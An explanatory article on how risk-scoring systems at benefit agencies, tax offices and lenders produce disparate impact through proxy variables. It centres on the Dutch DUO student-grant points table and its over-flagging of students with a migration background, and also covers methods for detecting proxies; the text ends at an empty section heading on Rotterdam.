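# Proxy variables and disparate impact in scoring systems that flag outliers as high risk

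## How a score turns an unusual record into a high-risk flag

Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and insurers handle far more people and claims than they can check by hand, so many use a scoring system to choose which ones to investigate. An *entity* is whatever the organisation scores: a person, household, firm, care provider, claim or tax return. A *scoring rule* is a fixed procedure that turns an entity's recorded characteristics into a number. Entities with high numbers get a *flag*, which marks them as "high risk" and sends them to an investigator. Even if the organisation doesn't record ethnicity or sex, one group can get far more flags than another, because ordinary variables often carry information about group membership. These are called *proxy variables*. Postcode is the usual example, in cities where ethnic groups live in different districts.

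The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as ethnicity, sex and disability, and people who share one of them form a *protected group*. *Disparate impact* is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group. Its European legal counterpart is indirect discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their protected characteristic, for example by adding ten points to every woman's score. Its European counterpart is direct discrimination.

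### From record to consequence

Few agencies publish how their scores work, but the French family benefit agency, CAF, describes almost all of a live system in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). CAF pays benefits to 13.8 million households a month, based largely on what they declare about their income, work and family. The rules are complicated and people get them wrong. The score's *target*, meaning what it is built to find, is one kind of error, an overpayment that totals at least €600 and has run for at least six months. CAF found such an overpayment in 18% of the files it checked at random.

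CAF scores each household using a set of recorded variables: whether the claimant's partner works, whether a child over 19 lives at home, which benefits the household receives and how much, and what has changed recently. CAF left out sex, address and nationality. Each variable has a weight, the amount by which it raises or lowers the score. Every month, CAF recalculates every household's score from the previous 24 months of data.

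The organisation then flags entities that score at or above a *cutoff*. Some agencies fix the cutoff in advance, but CAF instead gives its inspectors a list of households in descending order of score. The working cutoff is therefore wherever the inspectors run out of time, and CAF notes that more checks would take them further down the list. They can also depart from the list, for instance to plan a sensible route for a day of home visits.

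A person then examines the file. In 2024, under the previous version of the score, CAF staff made 166,000 checks that began this way, a third of them on site and the rest on paper. Seven per cent ended in a finding of fraud. Some of the other checks were still useful, since the target is any overpayment, honest or otherwise, but the figure shows that a flag alone does not establish fraud.

Finally, a high-risk flag can have consequences before an investigation reaches any finding. In Medicare, the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, a computer system gives care providers risk scores based on their billing. Contractors sort through the resulting leads, interview patients and providers, and visit premises. According to GAO's *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), an audit for the US Senate, the agency that runs Medicare cannot refuse a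 claim based on data analysis alone. It can, however, suspend all payments to a provider while it investigates.

### Three ways to build a score

Officials can simply set the points themselves. The Dutch student finance system, which *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reconstructs, worked like this:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₂ stands for points based on the student's age and distance from the parental home, R₃ for further points that also depend on age, and R₁ for a factor based on the type of education. That factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training and 1.0 for higher professional education. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk", and 60 to 79 meant "high risk". If two students each have 70 points before the multiplication, the one in higher professional education stays at 70, while the one in basic vocational training rises to 84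 and is rated "very high risk". Officials can write such a table without using any past cases, so it can rest entirely on their beliefs about who breaks the rules. That is sometimes enough, as with a Medicare rule that picks out providers who bill for more than 24 hours of care in a day, where the problem is obvious without statistics.

A statistical method can also learn the weights from past cases. CAF used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the odds that a file contains a large overpayment. In the version for the period since France began pre-filling income declarations, a partner without work multiplies the odds by 1.3, a child over 19 by 2.1, and more than €250 a month of the *prime d'activité* (a top-up for low-paid workers) by 2.6. Each characteristic has a fairly small effect alone, but the effects multiply, so a household with all three has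 about 7.1 times the odds of an otherwise identical household with none. If the household with none had a 5% chance of a large overpayment, the household with all three would have a chance of about 27%.

Learned weights are only as reliable as the cases used to produce them. CAF's weights come from 12,000 files that the agency selected at random and checked, so earlier suspicion did not shape the sample. By contrast, a Danish model for spotting sham jobs behind maternity benefit claims, one of several examined in Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), learned from roughly 30 known cases of fraud. That sample is very small and includes only fraud that was detected.

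A clean sample doesn't settle the argument over fairness either. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by a digital rights group that is challenging the French score in court, lists low income, unemployment, minimum income benefit and disability benefits among the factors that raise the score. CAF's 2026 version has no disability variable. CAF largely concedes the point about income, saying that the score does pick out poorer households more than better-off ones, but that this is unavoidable when entitlement to so many benefits depends on income.

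An *outlier detector* scores entities by how unusual they are, without using confirmed cases. Denmark's benefit agency, Udbetaling Danmark, pays higher rates of some benefits to single people, and it runs a model named "Really Single" to find recipients who may not be single. The model is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives the highest scores to the records that take the fewest splits to separate from the rest. The inputs that Amnesty International could identify include income, past cohabitation, the size of the home, and length of stay in the area and the country. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes an unusual record from a false one. It is hard for outsiders to know how much the agency relies on such methods, because it had up to 60 algorithms in use as of 2019 and Amnesty obtained documents on four, with many inputs blacked out.

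Organisations mix these approaches. Medicare uses fixed rules, learned models and comparisons between providers together. The US tax office, the IRS, compares returns with "norms" for similar returns. It derives those norms from audits of a random sample, so the comparison resembles outlier detection but relies on checked cases.

### Two senses of "outlier"

People who call a flagged entity an outlier may mean that its score is among the highest or that its record is far from what is usual. With an outlier detector these amount to the same thing, because the score measures that distance. With points or learned weights they can differ, as CAF's figures show. Some 58% of households in its sample drew between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits, yet drawing that amount raises a household's odds by half or more compared with drawing less. Legal guardians managed only 3% of files, but having a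 guardian cuts the odds to 0.3 times what they would otherwise be, since guardians help with the paperwork. An outlier detector that used the same variable would tend to rank those files higher because they are rare.

In the textbook definition, which the statistician Hawkins gave and *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) repeats, outliers are observations so far from the others as to "arouse suspicion that they were generated by a different process". This suspicion is statistical, since the different process might be fraud, or it might be a disability, a divorce or a large family. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) say that using these detectors for policing rests on a hope that being an outlier reflects being risky. Whether it does depends on the population and the variables, and the detector cannot check this.

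What an unusual record indicates depends largely on what the detector compares it with. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) contrasts card-fraud detection with benefit systems. A card-fraud system compares a purchase with where, when and how often the same cardholder usually shops. If her card suddenly buys electronics on another continent, something has probably happened to it. A benefit system compares a household with a norm for the whole population, such as a usual household composition, so the household may stand out just because it is demographically different. Amnesty concludes that anomaly detection in social security is *risk profiling*, which it defines as estimating how likely people are to break a rule. Here the estimate is based on characteristics they share with others, without concrete evidence of their own conduct. Amnesty does not apply this label to factual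 checks, such as comparing the income a taxpayer declares with the income the employer reports, but it adds that these checks can also affect some groups more than others.

This view comes from Amnesty International, which wants states to ban such profiling in social security, policing and migration. It fits the "Really Single" model well. Amnesty thinks the model puts three groups at risk: married couples who live apart because of a disability, older couples who keep separate homes, and multi-generational households, which are common in migrant communities. It infers this from the model's use of "unusual" living patterns, without a count of flagged households to support it. The contrast works less well between whole sectors, because the choice of comparison is what matters and one office can make several. Medicare compares a provider's billing with that provider's own past, as a card company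 would, and also with other providers in the same specialty or area. Its contractors consult health professionals to rule out innocent variation, such as a wave of seasonal illness.

### Counting right and wrong flags

In this invented example, a benefit agency has 10,000 claimants in two groups and, unlike most real agencies, knows exactly which claims contain an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
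| Claimants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases | 450 | 100 |
| Flagged | 450 | 120 |
| Flagged rightly | 180 | 48 |
| Flagged with nothing wrong | 270 | 72 |
| **Base rate** (real cases ÷ claimants) | 5% | 10% |
| **Flag rate** (flagged ÷ claimants) | 5% | 12% |
| **Precision** (flagged rightly ÷ flagged) | 40% | 40% |
| **True positive rate** (flagged rightly ÷ real cases) | 40% | 48% |
| **False positive rate** (flagged with nothing wrong ÷ all with nothing wrong) | 3.2% | 8.0% |

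The score is useful. Its precision is 40%, compared with a base rate of 5.5% among all claimants. Shekhar and colleagues set as a minimum that precision should exceed the base rate, since otherwise the agency could do as well by selecting claimants at random. An official who looked only at precision would also consider the score even-handed, because a flag is right equally often in both groups.

A blameless claimant in group B has an 8.0% chance of being flagged, about two and a half times that of a blameless claimant in group A. The scoring rule also fails *statistical parity*, the condition that all groups have the same flag rate, because it flags 12% of group B and 5% of group A. Group B's base rate is twice as high, which explains part of this gap, but its flag rate is 2.4 times as high. If B is a protected group and the scoring rule does not include group membership, this pattern raises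 the question of disparate impact. The agency cannot simply equalise all the measures, because they generally conflict when base rates differ.

### What a flag costs someone who did nothing wrong

Real precision can be lower than the invented 40%, and it can fall when a system moves from a pilot to regular use. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions scores housing benefit claims for possible fraud and error. In its pilot, two out of three high-risk cases that officials reviewed involved a wrong payment, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). After the pilot, two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate, according to official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). As a result, more than 200,000 people were investigated needlessly.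 Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the data, estimates that those checks cost the public about £4.4 million.

A flagged person faces at least a demand for documents or a visit, and the worry can be worse than the paperwork. One person whom Amnesty International interviewed about Danish benefit investigations compared the experience to "sitting at the end of the gun", according to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Udbetaling Danmark responds to such criticism by saying that a caseworker reviews every case before anything happens to the recipient. Amnesty accepts that caseworkers do this but objects to the selection itself.

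Agencies have a reason to act before they are sure. The Medicare agency told GAO that early payment suspensions stopped over 99% of the more than $4 billion that 15 providers tried to bill for urinary catheters patients never received. But suspending an honest provider's payments cuts off its income during the investigation.

A flag does the most harm when nobody checks it and it is treated as a finding. In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) describes MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan introduced for unemployment insurance in 2013. Over two years, it generated fraud accusations against more than 40,000 people with no human involvement, along with demands for repayment and penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Damaged credit scores kept some of the falsely accused from getting houses and jobs, and more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy.

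## A points table that over-flagged students with a migration background

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a points table to choose which students to investigate. The national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, later matched DUO's records with data on where students and their parents were born. Both the table and the matched figures are public, so readers can trace the disparity from the points to the home visits. In other cases, outsiders usually have to infer a disparity from complaints, because most organisations do not know the ethnic background of the people they flag.

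The investigations concerned a grant for students who live away from their parents. It was worth about €2,000 a year more than the grant for students at home, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, and some students claimed it while still living with their parents. In 2011 the responsible state secretary put the cost of these false claims at a few dozen million euros a year. A change in the law then allowed DUO to send investigators to students' addresses and fine them, and lowered the standard of proof. Over the following decade, DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

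### How the points worked

The formula given earlier, with its parts written out, is:

risk score = education factor × (distance-and-age points + registration adjustment)

Besides the 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education and the 1.0 for higher professional education, there were factors of 1.1 for the two higher vocational levels and 0.8 for university. Below the "high" and "very high" bands, which began at 60 and 80 points, a score of 40 to 59 meant "medium risk", 20 to 39 "low" and 1 to 19 "very low". These are some of the cells in the full table, which *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* reproduces, with no registration adjustment:

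| Age and distance from parents | Points | Lower vocational (×1.2) | Higher vocational (×1.1) | Higher professional (×1.0) | University (×0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20, 1–2 km | 85 | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 21–22, 1–2 km | 75 | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 21–22, 2–5 km | 65 | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 21–22, 5–10 km | 55 | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 21–22, 10–20 km | 30 | 36 | 33 | 30 | 24 |

Two 21-year-old students who live 3 km from their parents each start with 65 points. The one in lower vocational education ends up with 78 and is "high risk", while the one at university ends up with 52 and is "medium risk". If they were 19 and lived 1.5 km from their parents, the vocational student would score 102 and the university student 68. Both would be in the top two bands, but the vocational student would be much higher on the list.

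Under the points table, a university student aged 21 or 22 had to live more than 2 km from their parents' home to avoid a high-risk score. The distance was more than 5 km for a student in higher professional education and 10 km for a vocational student. A vocational student in a city of ordinary size could easily move out, stay in the city and still count as high risk.

Distance had the widest range of the three variables. A student aged 21 or 22 got 105 points for living at a different address in the same postcode as their parents and 15 for living more than 50 km away, a sevenfold difference. The highest education factor was only one and a half times the lowest.

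The registration adjustment added up to 30 points for older students who had moved out young and not changed address since. A 26-year-old in lower vocational education who lived 3 km from home normally scored 54, but she scored 90 if she had lived at the same address since she was 18. The designers presumably expected genuine students to move house occasionally.

If DUO had no address for the parents, it didn't know the distance and gave a score of zero, and this rule had a large effect.

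### How education and distance tracked migration background

DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to examine the system. The foundation's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses the Statistics Netherlands data. It counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. In 2014, the last year the grant was open to new students at every level, 22% of its 248,650 recipients had such a background.

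The share of students with a non-European background was 63.3% in lower vocational education and 13.2% at university. Leaving aside students in the same postcode as their parents, it fell steadily with distance, from 42.1% among those living within a kilometre of their parents to 11.1% among those more than 50 km away. Type of education and distance were therefore both proxies for a non-European background, and the table gave more points at the end of each scale where these students were concentrated.

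The table gave older students fewer points, and 43.2% of recipients aged 25 or over had a non-European background, far more than in the younger groups. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) correctly lists all three variables as correlated with race, but the points for age reduced the disparity instead of adding to it. The reduction was too small to cancel the effect of the other two variables.

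At three of the four education levels, a student's distance from home added a good deal of information about migration background. It added almost none in lower vocational education, where 57.5% of students living within a kilometre of home had a non-European background, compared with 53.5% of those living more than 50 km away. Among university students living more than 50 km from home, the share was only 9.5%.

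As a result, the score put students with a non-European background in the top two bands 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The rates were about 28% and 14% respectively, calculated from Algorithm Audit's counts.

The average combines different results for two subgroups. Children of non-European migrants made up 12.5% of recipients but 32.5% of the "very high risk" band. Students who had migrated themselves often got no score, because DUO had no address for their parents. They made up 9.5% of recipients but 26.4% of those with unknown risk.

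By 2019 this gap in the data had grown large enough to hide the disparity. New students in higher education could no longer get the grant, so most recipients were vocational students, and more than a fifth of all recipients had unknown risk. The headline ratio for that year was 0.9, which suggests that the score slightly favoured students with a non-European background. Among students with a known risk, though, about 48% of those with a non-European background were in the top two bands, compared with about 34% of everyone else.

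### What the officials added

DUO rated 42,800 students as high or very high risk in 2014 but could check only a few thousand, so a high score did not automatically lead to a home visit. According to Algorithm Audit's earlier report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), each official chose whom to check from a list of students in one region, working down from the highest score. The list included the students' scores, names, addresses and dates of birth.

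Officials first removed students such as couples, single parents and anyone in a student house. DUO had stopped checking student houses after 2013, when visits to 366 students in Groningen found little misuse. Officials were then instructed to pick out students with suspicious living arrangements, such as an address near their parents, a home with less than 12 square metres per resident, lodging with a family with small children, or a journey of more than an hour and a half to college. They could also move a student up the list for being young and living with relatives.

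Manual selection added more to the disparity than the score did. Students with a non-European background were 22% of recipients and 36.0% of those in the top two bands, but 63.2% of those whom officials selected. They were 6.2 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. In 2019, when the score's headline ratio was 0.9, the ratio after manual selection was 3.6.

Some of the 6.2 comes from the score, since officials used it. Algorithm Audit's counts imply that if officials had checked the same share of students from every background within each broad risk group (high, low and unknown), students with a non-European background would have been checked at about 1.7 times the rate of everyone else. The actual figure for the same comparison was about 6.

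This calculation is somewhat unfair to the officials. The high-risk group runs from 60 points to 180, and they were supposed to start at the top, where the share of students with a non-European background was higher. But it was 43.5% even in the "very high risk" band. If officials had drawn every check at random from that band, the ratio would have been about 2.7, which is still well short of 6. (The totals in the addendum conflict, with 2,810 students checked in one place and about 3,180 if you add up the risk groups. The shares by background are nearly the same either way.)

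It is less clear why the officials' choices were so lopsided. Algorithm Audit suspects that the instructions counted distance twice, once in the score and again in the selection. Students in the same postcode as their parents had an average score 3.7 times the overall average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because DUO checked only about 1% of recipients and took them mainly from the top of the list. Even if officials had used only the score, students living near their parents would have been overrepresented in visits by more than their average score suggests.

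The gap is harder to explain among students whom the score had already rated high risk. Officials selected roughly 11.5% of those with a non-European background, compared with 2.1% of those of Dutch origin, a 5.5-fold difference. The rules on floor space and on living with relatives may have contributed, and the exclusion of student houses may have too, if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in them. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose at this stage, and officials could see every student's name.

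### Whether the extra checks were justified

DUO could point out that its selection process found misuse about ten times as often as random checks did. In random samples, investigators found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. Among students whom DUO selected, they found it in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. These results reflect the score and the manual selection together, and nobody knows how well each would have performed separately.

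The results by background fit the critics' case less well than most people in the debate have acknowledged. Of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to be misusing the grant in the 2014 population, 86.3% had a non-European background. Of the 1,570 whom it visited and cleared, 45.5% did. So a visit led to a finding of misuse about 60% of the time for students with a non-European background and about 17% of the time for everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings among students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking, and calls this a "magnifying glass effect". But extra checks explain only why there were more findings, not why each check was more likely to produce one.

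Misuse may really have been more common in this group, officials may have had better leads on these students, or investigators may have been quicker to conclude that such a student did not live at the address. DUO made the findings itself, under the lowered standard of proof. Algorithm Audit could not tell whether misuse rates differed, because the random samples were too small, and it could not examine the visits. It found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's background.

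In 2014, about 1.3% of all recipients with a non-European background had a visit from DUO that found nothing wrong, three times the share among students of Dutch origin.

### Where the points came from

The table began as a local experiment in 2009, when DUO's predecessor and a team of benefit investigators in the Twente region started drawing up criteria and testing them on real cases. The early criteria included the distance between student and college, and the number of people registered at one address. According to Algorithm Audit, the criteria came from experience, common sense and searching lists of students by hand for patterns, such as two families each registering their child at the other's address.

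In 2010, DUO set the weights using data on 934 students. Nobody recorded how DUO chose these students, and the surviving spreadsheet no longer contains the formulas. If earlier suspicion determined who was in the sample, groups that investigators already watched closely would have received higher weights, and investigators using the score would have returned to those groups.

Algorithm Audit belatedly tested the risk factors on the random samples. It found consistent support for using distance, at least in some categories, but none for using age. For education, it found significant differences in the 2014 sample but not in the 2017 one. It also saw no good reason to have six risk bands when two would do. These negative results deserve some caution because the samples contained only 387 and 293 students, so they can have included only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. The 2017 sample also covered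 only vocational students, which rules out any comparison with universities. The test therefore did not refute the education factor, though it could not have confirmed it.

The stronger criticism is that DUO ran the system for a decade, and Algorithm Audit found no indication that it ever checked for indirect discrimination. DUO considered revising the table in 2015, when the grant closed to new students in higher education, but decided against it. A few years later, after a national scandal over childcare benefits in which another discriminatory algorithm had played a part, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly. It did not, since migration background was not one of the variables.

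### Missed warnings and the inquiry

DUO at first said that it had never received any warning of ethnic profiling, but it had received at least three, from two lawyers and a student, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*. Amnesty International adds that some DUO employees had raised concerns. Algorithm Audit, however, found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had pointed out the risk in using the three variables, which had been public since 2012. These accounts are compatible, since someone can complain that the checks seem to target migrants without knowing that the points table is part of the reason. Algorithm Audit was also working from documents that DUO supplied.

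In June 2023, three Dutch news organisations reported that lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes over the grant, of whom 367 had a migration background. The figure covers only students who found a lawyer, so it is weak evidence of the disparity's exact size, but the imbalance was too large to ignore. The reporting led the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to halt the use of the score. In written answers to parliament, Dijkgraaf (2023) called the signals very worrying and confirmed that he had announced an independent inquiry.

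The accounting firm PwC investigated the system and concluded that it had discriminated indirectly, and that officials had contributed through their choice of whom to examine, with more checks in areas where many immigrants lived (DutchNews.nl, 2024). PwC had to rely on migration figures for whole postcodes. Algorithm Audit had rejected that method because students may not resemble their neighbours, and it had no figures of its own on migration background until the Statistics Netherlands data arrived in May 2024. Dijkgraaf then told parliament that the bias looked "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

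### Apology, repayment and what came next

The government had already apologised on 1 March 2024, the day it published the PwC report. Three weeks later, members of parliament pressed Dijkgraaf on what the apology covered. In the lower house's record of the debate, *Fraudebestrijding door DUO* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the Socialist Party's Beckerman said Dijkgraaf was apologising for the process and the over-representation it caused, but not to people whom DUO had wrongly accused of fraud. She asked why he would not apologise to them, given that students had won court cases.

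The government changed its position considerably over the following months. In a written answer in the records of the Tweede Kamer (2024), it conceded that education type had not been a justified criterion, but noted that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover education type. In October, a district court annulled a decision to revoke a student's grant, on the grounds that DUO had selected the student using a discriminatory risk profile. In November, the Dutch data protection authority found that the score was indirectly discriminatory and that DUO's use of personal data was therefore unlawful, as Computable reported. The same month, the government announced that it would reverse every decision based on the system and repay the students, at a cost of €61 million.

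This remedy avoids working out which accusations were false, which would be nearly impossible years later. It also repays students who did misuse the grant. Amnesty International welcomed the repayment but thought the government had left the main question open. Neither the ministry nor the data protection authority had fully tested each criterion against discrimination law, and the government had not acknowledged discrimination against vocational students as such. Meanwhile, the ministry was planning a new version of risk-based checks.

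A Dutch state commission on discrimination has since advised against that course. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in 2026 the commission concluded that DUO had not sufficiently examined the alternatives to its algorithm and that the government should give up data-driven profiling. The commission recommends checking people at random or checking everyone. On DUO's past figures, random checks would find one case of misuse in about 28 visits, compared with one in fewer than three under the old system. Following the advice would spread visits evenly, but it would also mean either far more visits to honest students or far more undetected misuse.

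## What makes a variable a proxy and how proxies are found

Two of the variables in DUO's points table, distance from home and type of education, were proxies for migration background in the ordinary sense. But almost every variable carries a little information about some protected group, so an agency that deleted all such variables would have almost none left to use for scoring. Regulators and researchers have therefore proposed narrower definitions, and the same variable can be a proxy under one of them but not under another.

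### Three definitions, tried on a postcode

Two hypothetical towns each have 1,000 benefit claimants in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one. In both, group B makes up 60% of claimants in the north and 10% in the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants in group A | 400 | 900 |
| Claimants in group B | 600 | 100 |
| **Town 1:** error rate in group A | 10% | 10% |
| **Town 1:** error rate in group B | 20% | 20% |
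| **Town 2:** error rate in both groups | 16% | 11% |
| Claims with errors, in either town | 160 | 110 |

In Town 1, members of group B make more errors wherever they live, perhaps because the forms are in their second language. In Town 2, people in the north make more errors whichever group they belong to, perhaps because a local rent scheme has complicated rules.

If correlation with the group is enough to make a variable a proxy, postcode is a proxy in both towns. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) sets out a stricter definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a variable is a proxy only if it predicts the target entirely because of its association with the group. The test is whether the variable still predicts the target within each group. In Town 1 it doesn't, because members of group B have a 20% error rate in both districts. Postcode is therefore a proxy there. In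 Town 2 postcode still predicts errors within each group, so it is not a proxy, however closely it tracks group membership.

An agency that doesn't record group membership can't tell these towns apart. In both, it sees a 16% error rate in the north and 11% in the south, so it would build the same scoring rule. If it flagged every claim from the north, it would flag 86% of group B and 31% of group A in either town.

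The disagreement is sharpest for variables that track the group and also predict the target in their own right, which probably describes most variables that agencies want to use. Under the Federal Reserve definition, postcode in Town 1 would stop being a proxy if it had even slight predictive value of its own, although nearly all of its usefulness would still come from group membership. Sharma instead objects that the definition ties a variable's status to one target. The same postcode could be a proxy in a fraud model but not in a model of late payment, and nobody could tell whether it was a proxy in either model without data on outcomes.

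Under a causal definition, a variable is a proxy if group membership affects the variable and the variable affects the score. Postcode usually qualifies as a proxy for ethnicity in both towns, because family ties, housing policy and discrimination by landlords influence where people live. It is a proxy for disability if disabled people move north for the adapted housing there. If instead an old factory in the north makes residents ill, postcode affects disability rather than the reverse, so it is not a proxy, even if the correlation is identical. Data on postcodes and disability alone can't show which explanation is right, so anyone who uses the causal definition has to bring in outside knowledge and defend it.

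The correlation definition is the most useful for tracing where a disparity comes from, because it is the only one based on correlation alone, and group B's flag rate is the same in both towns. It also covers many variables that an agency may have good reasons to use. Whether those reasons are good enough is a separate question, which is partly decided in advance under the Federal Reserve definition because it doesn't count such variables as proxies.

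### Why deleting a variable often fails

Many organisations try to prevent discrimination by leaving group membership out of the data, but this was not enough in DUO's case. If errors are more common in one group, a model trained without group membership will give weight to whichever variables correlate with it.

Deleting the most obvious proxy may not help much. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, and records five yes-or-no characteristics, such as renting, having moved recently or having more than two children. Each is true of 60% of group B and 30% of group A. Suppose also that, within each group, having one characteristic doesn't make the others more likely.

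| Characteristics recorded | Group B members with all of them | Group A members with all of them | Share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 33% |
| 4 | 259 | 65 | 80% |
| 5 | 156 | 19 | 89% |

Any one characteristic is weak evidence, since two-thirds of the people who have it are in group A. But 89% of people with all five are in group B, and if the agency deletes one characteristic, 80% of people with the other four are still in group B. Real characteristics overlap more than these do (people who rent also move more often), so each extra one adds less evidence, but real systems also use far more than five.

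This matters even if the model never infers who is in group B. If each characteristic adds 10 points, people with all five get 50 extra points, and eight out of nine of those people are in group B. If the agency deletes one characteristic and retrains the model, the other four may get larger weights to compensate.

Following Weerts and colleagues, Sharma calls a single variable that reveals a person's group a *simple proxy* and a set of variables that together reveal it a *complex proxy*. In practice, most tests look for simple proxies.

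### Testing variables one at a time

The usual test measures how strongly each variable is associated with the protected group, for instance with a correlation coefficient. It requires a sample in which group membership is known or estimated. The tester ranks the variables by strength of association and reviews the highest. According to Sharma, US lenders often combine these figures with staff judgement and keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.

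A correlation coefficient is an average over everybody, so it can miss a value that is rare but very revealing. Sharma proposes to measure a variable's *proxy capacity* by its most revealing value instead. The steps are:

1. For a variable with categories, calculate the group's share among the people in each category. For a numeric variable, sort people into bins, for example ten of equal size, and calculate the share in each bin.
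2. Take the highest share. Since small categories produce high shares by chance, use the lower end of a confidence interval.
3. Call the variable a proxy if this figure reaches a cutoff.

Smaller bins can find smaller pockets, but they also produce more false alarms.

Sharma tested the method on 10,000 invented records in which the group made up 20% of the population. One variable had a pocket, a middle range in which nearly everyone belonged to the group. At the strongest setting, the variable's correlation with the group was 0.02, which suggests almost no relationship, but the group made up 91% of people in the range where its share was highest. For a yes-or-no value that only 1% of people had, the correlation was 0.19 and the group's share was 92%. Sharma built these variables to contain the pattern the method is designed to detect, so the experiment shows that averages can miss a pocket,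 but not how often real data contain one.

The cutoff is the most original part. A fixed cutoff, such as a 95% share, treats groups very differently depending on their size. If the group is half the population, a value reaches 95% when members are 19 times as likely as non-members to have it. For a group that makes up 3% of the population they must be 614 times as likely, and for one that makes up 80%, only 4.75 times. Small minorities would hardly ever have a proxy. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, known as the *Bayes factor*, and calculates the cutoff from it:

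T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

T is the cutoff, B is the chosen Bayes factor and π is the group's share of the population. With B at 19, the cutoff is 83% for a group that makes up a fifth of the population and 14% for one that makes up 0.8%.

In a US census dataset, 89% of people married and living with a spouse were men, but the test did not flag this value as a proxy for being male, because men were 67% of the dataset and the cutoff for them was 97.5%. The test did flag birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the category "other race". Only 20% of the people born there were in that category, but that was about 25 times its share of the whole dataset. The test also flagged obvious proxies, such as "husband" for men and birth in China or Vietnam for Asian Americans. It found none for American Indians, because they were not concentrated enough among the people with any one value.

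The formula treats groups of different sizes alike, but it doesn't determine B. In another dataset, from California, Sharma set B at 3 and found that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for "some other race", because the measured share of 29% exceeded the 28% cutoff. With B at 19, as in the other experiments, the cutoff would have been about 72%, and education would have fallen well below it. Sharma leaves the choice to each organisation and suggests using variables that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as a reference point. That would make current practice the standard and allow a new variable to reveal as much about race as the accepted ones do. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, and he acknowledges that the framework takes a lender's perspective.

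The method is also limited to simple proxies, as Sharma says. In the five-characteristic example, each characteristic has a Bayes factor of 2 and would pass even if B were 3. Someone with all five has a combined factor of 32, well over 19.

### Testing the inputs together

To find complex proxies, a tester can train a second model to predict group membership from all the inputs at once, then check its predictions on data held back from training. A common measure is the chance that the model ranks a random group member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one of the five characteristics this figure is 0.65, with four it is 0.80 and with five it is 0.83. Because the figure drops so little from five to four, the agency can tell before it changes anything that deleting one characteristic will achieve little.

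This test can raise a false alarm because an input may reveal the group without affecting the score, for example if its weight is zero. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a test based on how the inputs affect the score. It uses *Shapley values*, which divide an entity's score among the variables to show how much each one raised or lowered it. In a simple points table, a variable's Shapley value is the points an entity got for it minus the average for that variable. The tester calculates these values for every entity and trains a model to predict group membership from them alone. If the model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the score treats the groups differently.

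A second model that predicts group membership from a score's Shapley values can find a disparity that doesn't show up in flag rates. Suppose a score adds 10 points for a northern postcode and subtracts 10 for a large family, and most of group B have both while most of group A have neither. The two groups end up with similar scores and similar flag rates, but their Shapley values differ, so the second model can tell them apart. Someone in group B who lives in the north and has no children gets the extra 10 points without the deduction.

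It is less clear that beating chance proves unequal treatment. The scoring rule is the same for everyone, and the Shapley values will differ between groups whenever the score uses a variable that is distributed differently between them, even if there is a good reason to use it. Postcode would trigger the test in Town 2 just as in Town 1. Ferrara has a separate test that deals with this. It removes the part of both the ranking and group membership that the accepted variables can explain, then checks whether the remainders are still associated. Somebody has to decide which variables to accept, though, which brings back the disagreement over definitions.

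Testers can also give everyone the same value for one variable, calculate all the scores with the existing model, and repeat this with another value. The difference between the two sets of scores is the effect of that variable alone. Or they can delete the variable, retrain the model, and compare the flag rates. Only retraining shows what deletion would achieve, but it requires the original outcomes as well as the inputs, and outsiders rarely get those.

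### Rotterdam's language variables

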